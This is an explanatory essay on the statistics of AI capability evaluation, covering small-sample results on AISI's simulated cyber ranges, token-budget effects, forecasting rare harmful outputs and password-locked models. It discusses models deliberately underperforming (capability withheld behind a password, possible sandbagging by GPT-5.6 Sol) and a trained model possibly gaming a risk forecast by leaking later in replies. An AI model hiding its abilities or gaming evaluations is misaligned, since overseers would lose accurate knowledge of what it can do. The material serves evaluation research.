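Newer models can complete longer tasks, but they still have trouble with long ones. With the same method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of checkers puzzles with 17 pieces on each side, which take 323 moves. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models solved about 1% of long chains of binary calculations without running code and 88% when they could run it.

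*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests models on simulated scientific research. A strong model solved most single questions and short projects, but only 8 of 14 projects with eight stages, while a scripted solver completed 13. If all stages were equally hard and independent, the model's success rate would be about 93% per stage. That estimate is rough because there were so few projects, and the failures could equally have come from one or two difficult stages.

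Researchers still disagree about how to describe the collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles, attributes it to a limit on how well a model can track the puzzle's state. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a compounding-error model, in which solution length is one of three things that make a puzzle hard. For the Tower of Hanoi, the evidence favours accumulated error, with per-move accuracy falling over long answers and perhaps some giving up.

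### Signs of failure before the answer

If models give up because a problem is too hard, some sign of this should appear before they fail. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, looked for such a sign in four reasoning models working on contest mathematics. They counted confident phrases, such as "I think it's correct", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure". The final answer was always wrong when uncertain phrases were more common, and was right 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, when confident phrases were.

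They also examined the models' internal activity at the last token of the question, before any reasoning. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether the model would solve the question.

This result may be less impressive than it sounds, because the questions came from contests of different difficulty and a classifier could do well just by recognising the harder contests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may partly reflect how difficult a question is. Even if a signal predicts failure, that doesn't show that the model uses it to decide how hard to try. Testing that would require changing the signal and seeing whether the length of the reasoning also changes.

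Zhang and colleagues used the signals to save computing power. When their monitor predicts failure, it shortens or prevents the reasoning and has the model give only a brief outline of an approach. This reduced token use by 63% to 94% while largely preserving accuracy. But it also makes the system give up by design. If a model solves a problem once in 50 tries, the monitor will probably class the problem as unsolvable, and a tester who leaves the monitor on could then run thousands of trials without seeing a success.

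## Simulated network attacks: few attempts and limited token budgets

A token budget can also end a run too early, and this matters most on tasks that take hours. Some of the longest tasks in safety testing are AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to take over on its own through a long chain of steps. One attempt can take more than a day and cost hundreds of dollars, so AISI usually makes only five to fifteen attempts per model.

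In the spring of 2026, AISI had two ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

### From none to three in ten

In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It did not complete Cooling Tower. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

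It looks as if the model gained an ability in a few weeks, but the numbers are too small to show that on their own. AISI's April post doesn't give the number of attempts at Cooling Tower. If there were ten, as on The Last Ones, the zero-event bound allows a success rate of up to 26%. To compare the two versions, suppose they were equally good, so that the three successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts. The chance that all three fall in the newer version's ten is

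(10 × 9 × 8)/(20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.105

This is the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, and it is above the usual 5% cutoff. It would have been below the cutoff with four successes out of ten (p = 0.043), or with 16 failures in April instead of ten.

The April version's ten failures don't prove that it was worse than the version that succeeded in three of ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a success rate as low as 9%, and a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 40% of the time. A model with a 30% success rate would do so only 3% of the time, but three successes in ten don't establish that the rate is 30%.

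The rise from 3 to 6 successes on the other range, The Last Ones, is also weak evidence by itself (p = 0.18), but two equally good versions would seldom differ this much on both ranges. A test that combines the ranges, still assuming ten attempts at Cooling Tower in April, gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the newer version is probably better.

That still wouldn't show whether the April version could ever complete Cooling Tower. The newer checkpoint has different weights, so its successes don't show that the April result was a false negative. Only more attempts by the April version could show that, and AISI would need 29 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the true success rate were 10%.

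### Twelve out of twelve

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved it in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it.

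| Range | Model | Successes | 95% lower limit on success rate | 95% upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April | 0 of 10 (assumed) | 0% | 26% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |
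| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% | 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% | 100% |

A dozen runs are plenty here. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had made only two attempts and failed both. If the models were equally capable, the chance that the only two failures in 14 attempts would both be Sol's is 1 in 91. Small samples are useful for distinguishing "nearly always" from "hardly ever", but a claim of absence requires distinguishing "never" from "one time in ten", and they are bad for that.

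The contrast shows that Sol is much worse than the Astra models at this task under these conditions, but not that Sol can't do it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Sol also nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so it isn't generally weak at such attacks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so refusal is unlikely to explain Sol's failures, but Sol could still have withheld the ability for some other reason.

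Perfect scores also hide differences in time and cost. Both Astra models have the same success rate, but Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at median costs of $168 and $429. At GPT-6 Astra's medians, the 299 failed runs needed to bound a success rate below 1% would cost about $128,000 and take 530 days if run one after another. AISI could save time by running many at once, but the cost would remain, which is probably why nobody does this for every model.

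### What completed steps add

On The Last Ones, AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes. With 10 million tokens per run, AISI found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A pass-fail score would have hidden this progress and made the first success look sudden, because no model finished the range before April 2026.

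Step counts can also help to compare models, but only modestly. In the April tests, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, each over ten runs with 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed three of its runs and Opus 4.6 completed none, which is the same weak result as before. How much the six-step gap adds depends on how much the runs varied. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. This difference alone implies a standard deviation of at least 7 steps. If Opus 4.6 varied as much, the gap is at most about two standard errors. That is better evidence than the completions provide, but it isn't overwhelming.

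A model that completes 22 of 32 steps isn't necessarily two-thirds of the way to taking over the network, because the steps differ in difficulty and one impossible step is enough to block a run. Estimating the full success rate from completed steps requires an assumption about the steps that no run has reached.

The most useful thing about partial progress is that it shows where the runs stop. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower. AISI therefore pointed out that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. One can write the success rate as a product:

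P(complete the range) = P(get through the IT sections) × P(finish the industrial part, having got through)

If all ten runs stopped in the IT sections, the second factor had no trials, and its upper limit is 100%. If four had reached the industrial part and failed there, the limit would be 53%. So the reported number of runs can be much larger than the number that tested the ability in question.

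The remedy is to start some runs past the obstacle, much as researchers got around a chimpanzee's vocal tract by teaching it sign language. AISI plans something similar for Zero Energy. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold inside, so the 12 successes are weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

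The Decoder notes that AISI's tests can't distinguish a model that lacks hacking skills from one that can't keep a plan going through a long attack. Testing each step of the attack separately would help, because a model that does every step well on its own but fails the whole attack probably can't keep a plan going.

### More runs or longer runs

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model would have scored 0 of 12, and the zero-event bound would have put its success rate below 22%. That bound would have been correct for five-hour runs, but the model's success rate without the limit was at least 78%. Repeating the five-hour test a thousand times would have given little evidence of this higher rate. A few runs might have finished early by chance, and a tester would reasonably have concluded that success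 was rare.

Too small a token budget can also hide a capability. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. The quickest run cost $50, so it used about 22 million tokens if cost is roughly proportional to tokens. AISI tested some older models on The Last Ones with only 10 million tokens per run. With that budget, GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably have failed every run on Zero Energy.

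An engineering example shows how large the effect can be. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) had AI agents work on the design of electrical converters and the networks they connect to. One configuration passed 1 of 48 runs, then 32 of 62 when the researchers doubled the output limit. After the first 48 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate was 9.5%. More runs with the original output limit would have narrowed the estimate, probably towards 2%, but would not have moved it towards the 52% reached with the larger limit.

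Runs with the larger limit also used far fewer tokens per success. If every run used its full limit, the first set used 48 times the smaller limit for one success. The second set used 124 times the smaller limit for 32 successes, or about four times that limit per success.

Li and colleagues point out that the model has no information about its token budget unless the software reports it. Without that report, the model can't respond to a shrinking budget by speeding up, skipping a check or submitting what it has. Some failures under a tight limit may therefore come from poor pacing, which a tester could reduce by reporting the remaining budget to the model.

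Low limits can still be useful for comparing models over time. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating how long a hacking task models can complete. Without that cap, success rates on its suite of short tasks are too high to calculate the estimate. AISI says the resulting estimate understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it succeeded every time on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

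### When more tokens help and when they don't

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of more tokens varies greatly, so testers cannot assume that more tokens would have turned a failure into a success. The researchers, most of them at AISI, ran six models on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge, and added AISI's earlier data from hacking puzzles and The Last Ones. Each model had five runs at every task, with and without being told whether its answers were right.

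These tests differed from ordinary ones in three ways: models got far more tokens, the software replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary when the text became too long, and models could submit up to 999 answers per run, with credit for the best one. The next table shows what the extra tokens added, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Gain in percentage points |
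|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (points on its own scale) |

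HealthBench is the clearest counterexample, because models got 625 times as many tokens and improved by only a third of a point. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is less surprising, because the budget was already large and didn't quite double. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro use between about half a million and 16 million tokens, and the table shows the gain from the top of that range. A tester who uses only half a million tokens could be missing a much larger gain.

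The models had room to improve even on HealthBench, where allowing repeated submissions raised the share of runs above a fixed quality mark by 14 percentage points, mostly within three submissions. Some of this gain comes from scoring only the best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last one instead, results fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They caution that a flat result is specific to their testing procedure, and that other tools or ways of dividing the tokens might have produced larger gains.

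On some benchmarks, extra submissions helped more when the model learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. An attacker usually learns whether an attempt worked, so tests with feedback are often more realistic for dangerous abilities.

They also compared one long run with several shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens worked best on questions that a model answers from scratch, as in HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. It worked worst on tasks where the model changes files or systems, because each new run has to repeat the groundwork. Network attacks are tasks of this kind, so extra attempts do the least to make up for a small token budget there.

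Newer models gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while later ones generally kept improving. A budget large enough to show what last year's model could do may therefore be too small for this year's, and testers who keep the budget fixed could miss more capabilities as models improve.

To find out what had improved, McFadyen and colleagues separated "reach", the share of tasks a model can solve, from "reliability", how often it solves those tasks. To exclude lucky successes, they counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Both measures rose with newer models on most benchmarks, but reach and reliability are hard to tell apart with five runs per task. A model that solves a task 20% of the time would solve it at least twice in only 26% of five-run tests. If a newer model solves it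 60% of the time, that figure is 91%. The newer model would appear to have gained an ability that the older one already had. So some of the gain in reach is probably a gain in reliability, as in the dispute over reinforcement learning.

### When to stop a run

A tester who accepts all this still has to stop somewhere. Suppose the tester makes independent runs, each with the same token limit, until one succeeds. The average cost is

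average tokens per success = (average tokens used per run) / (share of runs that succeed)

A higher limit raises both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with electricity. A larger token budget raised the success rate, but each failed run also used more energy.

The best token limit depends on whether a long run is close to success or stuck. In a hypothetical network attack, half of a model's runs get stuck permanently. The other half need 30 million tokens of groundwork, after which they have a constant chance of success with each further token and take another 30 million tokens on average to succeed.

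| Token limit per run | Runs that succeed | Average tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0% | no success at any cost |
| 40 million | 14% | 277 million |
| 60 million | 32% | 172 million |
| 80 million | 41% | 166 million |
| 120 million | 48% | 188 million |
| 200 million | 50% | 261 million |

A limit of about 80 million tokens per run uses the fewest tokens per success. A limit of 200 million wastes a lot of tokens on dead ends, but uses only 57% more per success. At 30 million, the model never succeeds. A tester with a billion tokens could make 33 runs at that limit, all of which would fail, and would report a success rate below 9%. When testers don't know how much groundwork a task takes, it is safer to set the limit too high than too low.

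In practice, they can look at whether success is still rising when the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues used this rule:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They called a curve flat if this growth was below one percentage point for a tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on AISI's hacking puzzles at 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint near the top and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score. A low, flat curve like Sonnet's is much better evidence of a missing ability than a low score alone.

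But a single run can change whether the rule counts a curve as flat or rising. With 100 tasks and five runs at each, one success late in the budget adds 0.2 percentage points and the curve still counts as flat, but a second brings the increase to 0.4 and the curve counts as rising. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so one late success added 1.7 points, and a curve there counted as flat only if no run succeeded in the second half of the budget. Anyone who uses such a rule to decide when to stop should first check how many late successes would change the result.

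Another option is to stop a run when the model seems stuck. In the same study, a second model ended a run once it judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. This saves tokens without cutting off runs that are still making progress, but it may end a run in which the model would have changed course on its next try.

Another advantage of a few long runs over many short ones is that they also give a rough success rate for every shorter limit. A run of 100 million tokens, for example, shows whether the model had succeeded after 10 million, 20 million or 50 million. This doesn't hold for a model that knows its limit and paces itself, because it might have worked faster with a smaller one. Short runs, however many there are, don't show how often the model would succeed in longer ones.

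## Forecasting rare outputs: rates too small to observe

Even if every run is long enough, all of them will fail when success is rare enough. People send popular language models billions of queries a day, so an output that appears once in ten million answers would occur hundreds of times a day, but a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates by extrapolating from near misses, sampling for much longer, and multiplying the success rates of a task's stages.

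### A line through the ten highest scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a model assigns a probability to an output even if it never produces it. A tester can get the exact chance that the model would write a chosen sentence in reply to a given query by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in the sentence. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 10%, the chance is one in ten billion, and the tester can find it with one calculation instead of tens of billions of samples.

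They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. They calculate it for every query in a test set and turn it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher score. They then take the ten highest scores and pair each with its survival probability, S, the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. Through these ten points they fit a straight line:

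ln S = aψ + b

Among n queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that a single query in n reaches. Setting S = 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as floods. The highest values of many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and in one of them, the Gumbel, ln S falls in a nearly straight line. Jones and colleagues expect that pattern here mostly by analogy with how models improve during training, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

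Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in a million, the tenth highest is one in 100 million, and the eight in between lie on the line joining them. The slope a is then about −8.0 and the intercept b about −27.9.

| Share of queries scoring this high | Score ψ | Chance of the target output | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
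| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have found the target less than twice in a million repetitions. But if the line holds, the average chance per query is about three in 100 million, so 100 million queries would produce the target about three times. About 96% of that risk comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, where the line extends beyond the data.

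The forecast is also sensitive to luck. If the best query's probability had been one in 100,000 and the other nine had stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18 times higher.

### How far off the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions, and the target was usually one fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked them against larger samples. Their method fitted a line to the top ten scores, and for comparison they fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

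| Quantity forecast | Queries tested | Queries forecast | Error, straight line | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of the fixed sentence | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of the fixed sentence appearing at least once | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest chance of useful instructions, measured by sampling | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 0.17 | Too little data |
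| Highest chance of a misaligned choice, such as seeking power | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The forecasts erred in the dangerous direction, by being too low, 34% of the time.

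The small errors in the last two rows are less impressive than they look, because the probabilities there were much higher and left less room for error. In the sampling test, assuming that the large sample's highest probability would equal the small sample's gave an error of 0.47, though the straight line still did clearly better.

Checking a forecast required the larger set of queries it predicted, so no forecast went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the number tested. Going from thousands of queries to billions would mean forecasting across about six. Test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the experiments don't show what happens when attackers change their methods.

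### Later tests

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the chance of any harmful answer. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of prompts, but 74.0% of prompts produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

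The language model that judged these answers may have flagged some of them wrongly. But if it errs about equally often on every model, Olmo's result means that false alarms explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 points.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and each is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The original's rate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method requires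 access to the model's weights, and it can miss kinds of harm that the altered model rarely produces.

They also found that rewording a query can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one offensive question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was five in a trillion, but one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. Using 30% of the reworded queries, they predicted the worst cases in the other 70% quite well. This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the forecast covered only 2.3 times as many queries as it was based on, and the random split put rewordings of most questions in both parts.

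Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report the least favourable test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the straight-line method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude, from 250 prompts to 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

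The method can fail in two ways. The tail may curve, as it does even for a normal distribution, or the test set may lack a rare kind of query. In a game where users try to make a model reveal a password, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts will contain none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts will contain at least one about 94% of the time. If the test set contains none, its scores are of very little use for predicting the worst case in deployment.

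Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until the forecast fits, which cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. They warn that this training might lower a model's measured risk without making it safer, for instance if the model learns to reveal the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger trained models and found no leaks.

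### Sampling until something works

When many answers count as correct, a tester can keep sampling until one passes. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled until they had r successes (r was 1 or 2) and estimated the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of tries. They gave up on a question after about 100,000 tries. Unlike pass@k with a fixed number of samples, this method uses more samples on harder questions.

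A single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If it comes on try 10,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 2,700. When testing stops at the r-th success, on try K, the estimate r/K is also too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very large value. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the estimate averages about nine times the true rate if testing stops at the first success, and about twice the true rate if it stops at the second. With two or more successes, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes this bias.

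If a tester has to stop before seeing a success, the data resemble those from a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applies survival analysis to this case. Its method predicts the minimum number of answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one, and the prediction holds for a chosen share of prompts.

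### Sudden abilities or coarse tests?

Hu and colleagues wanted to settle whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted from the smaller models' results. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps were a "mirage" created by scoring. Even if a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, its score on a test that requires a perfect answer can stay near zero and then rise sharply.

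Hu and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing scoring and took more samples. They trained models of 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on writing programs, reasoning about dates and naming films from emoji. The last task is a standard example of an emergent ability. The largest model named the right film in 0.26% of tries. A model with that success rate would score zero 77% of the time on a test that asked 100 such questions once each.

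The small models' success rates, p, were tiny but rose steadily with model size. ln(−ln p) was close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Jones and colleagues later used the same double logarithm to compare queries. Hu and colleagues used the smaller models to predict four results for the largest. The prediction they highlight was off by 0.05%, but the other three were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one.

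Eight other tasks, which asked models to pick up strange patterns from a few examples, did not follow the line. On five, success rose faster than the line predicts, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the remaining three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit of 100,000 tries.

Later work has mostly found that coarse scoring explains some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scores on multiple-choice exams with the probability of the correct answer and still found a tipping point once a model predicted text well enough. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same size trained on the same data from different random starting points could show either a sudden jump or steady improvement. The chance that a training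 run learns the skill at all may be what changes smoothly with size. If so, a smaller model's failure could be bad luck in training, and more sampling from that model would not reveal that.

Prediction has also proved unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that results on a task usually followed no predictable trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a count in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and concludes that better measures reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. So if a small model never succeeds on a short test, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, but detecting a small success rate often won't show when a larger model will become good at the task.

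### Multiplying milestones

For long tasks, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 to split the work into milestones and start the agent at each one in turn, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimated success rate is the product

P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 2) × …

If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, it should complete the task about once in 10,000 runs. Observing a success directly would likely take thousands of full runs. With 100 tries at each milestone, the estimated completion rate would have a relative standard error of about 60%, which is precise enough to tell a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100.

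In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared such estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and took 100 samples at each milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every milestone's answer in order, the actual rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for one task. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

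The agents found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks for their natural order, so the problem is probably worse for tasks without one, such as debugging a large program. The test also provides little evidence about very rare successes, since 100 full runs are too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000.

Phuong and colleagues used another method for tasks on which the agent fails a milestone. An expert looks through the agent's proposed next steps, from most to least probable, and picks the first useful one. Picking the i-th proposal multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is at most one half. So an agent that proposed only useful steps would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024 on a ten-step task, even though its true success rate was 100%. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task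 and almost unrelated to the actual rates.

Milestones can also produce a very low bound from very few trials. The four-step record that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed, with ten failures at each step, came from Phuong and colleagues' tests of two Gemini models. By multiplying across the steps, Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures of the complete task would have bounded it only at about 9%, at the same 97.5% level.

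That multiplication gives a badly wrong estimate if the steps share a hidden cause, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose that in one of every ten attempts, the agent happens on an approach that completes all four steps, and in the rest it completes none. Testing each step separately would give four success rates of 10% and an estimate of one in 10,000, but the true rate is one in ten.

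Newer methods set the milestones from the data. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, in which the tester scores many cases by how close they come to the rare event, discards the lowest-scoring ones, generates new cases similar to the rest, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a closely related method to models whose weights the tester can't see. Both methods need a score that rises as cases get closer to the event, and there is no such score for an ability that appears all at once.

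### Zero, or just very small?

| Route | What the tester needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the highest scores | A probability for each query | The tail stays straight, and the test set contains every important kind of query |
| Importance sampling | Model weights and an altered, less safe version | The altered version fails in the same ways as the original |
| Sampling until success | An automatic check, a lot of computing power and a chance level near zero | Success is common enough to appear before the limit |
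| Multiplying milestones | A starting point for each stage | There is only one route, and the agent does equally well when it gets there by itself |

None of these methods can show that a rate is exactly zero. A query with p = 0 would have a score of minus infinity, so no line could include it. Rates of exactly zero are rare, because a language model gives every token some probability unless the software cuts off the least likely ones. The fitted line also keeps rising, so it predicts that any output will become likely with enough queries. In the worked example, the forecast chance for the worst query passes one third at a trillion queries.

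The true scores might instead stop rising at the worst query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries would usually look the same either way, just as trapping records can look the same whether or not some animals are almost impossible to catch. Sampling until success has a similar limitation, since any run of failures is compatible with a low enough success rate.

When a task is split into milestones, multiplying the observed success rates gives an estimate of zero if the agent never passes one of them, however few tries it had. Phuong and colleagues avoided this with a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely. After ten failures at a milestone, the average success rate under that prior is 1 in 12, and four such milestones give about 1 in 21,000 for the whole task. An agent that could never pass any of the milestones would get the same figure.

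## Password-locked models: when more trials cannot help

More trials can reveal an ability that a model shows only rarely, but they don't help if the same obstacle blocks every trial. To study this, researchers train models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the ability is there, so they can check which tests detect it.

Fabien Roger described the idea in the post *Password-locked models* and predicted that a little training on good answers would remove the lock. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five kinds of task: contest mathematics, programming, explaining mistakes in code, multiple-choice exams, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Without the password, each model answered like a much weaker one.

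On MATH, a set of 12,500 contest problems, the locked model got about 3% right without the password and about 45% with it. On the multiple-choice exams, where random guessing would score 25%, it got 35% without the password and roughly 60% with it. A model locked on both mathematics and programming got 5% without the password and nearly 30% with it.

Better prompts didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues put up to ten solved problems in the prompt, guessed passwords, and tried two well-known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Only near-copies of the password raised the mathematics score.

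### A thousand failures with one cause

Suppose a tester who knows nothing about the lock gives the model 1,000 MATH problems. The model gets about 30 right, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 2% to 4%. That is a good estimate of how the model does without the password, but it is more than 40 percentage points below what the model can do. Another 9,000 problems would only narrow the interval.

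The trials all fail for the same reason, so for the purpose of detecting a locked ability they are worth about as much as one. To see how this affects a claim of absence, take a simpler test on which a weak model always fails and a capable one succeeds 45% of the time. The tester starts with even odds that the model is capable. If a share λ of capable models are locked and therefore always fail, the probability that the model is capable after n failures is

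P(capable) = [λ + (1 − λ) × 0.55^n] / [1 + λ + (1 − λ) × 0.55^n]

| Failures in a row | Chance the model is capable, if no models are locked | Chance the model is capable, if 10% of capable models are locked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 37% |
| 5 | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 9.1% |

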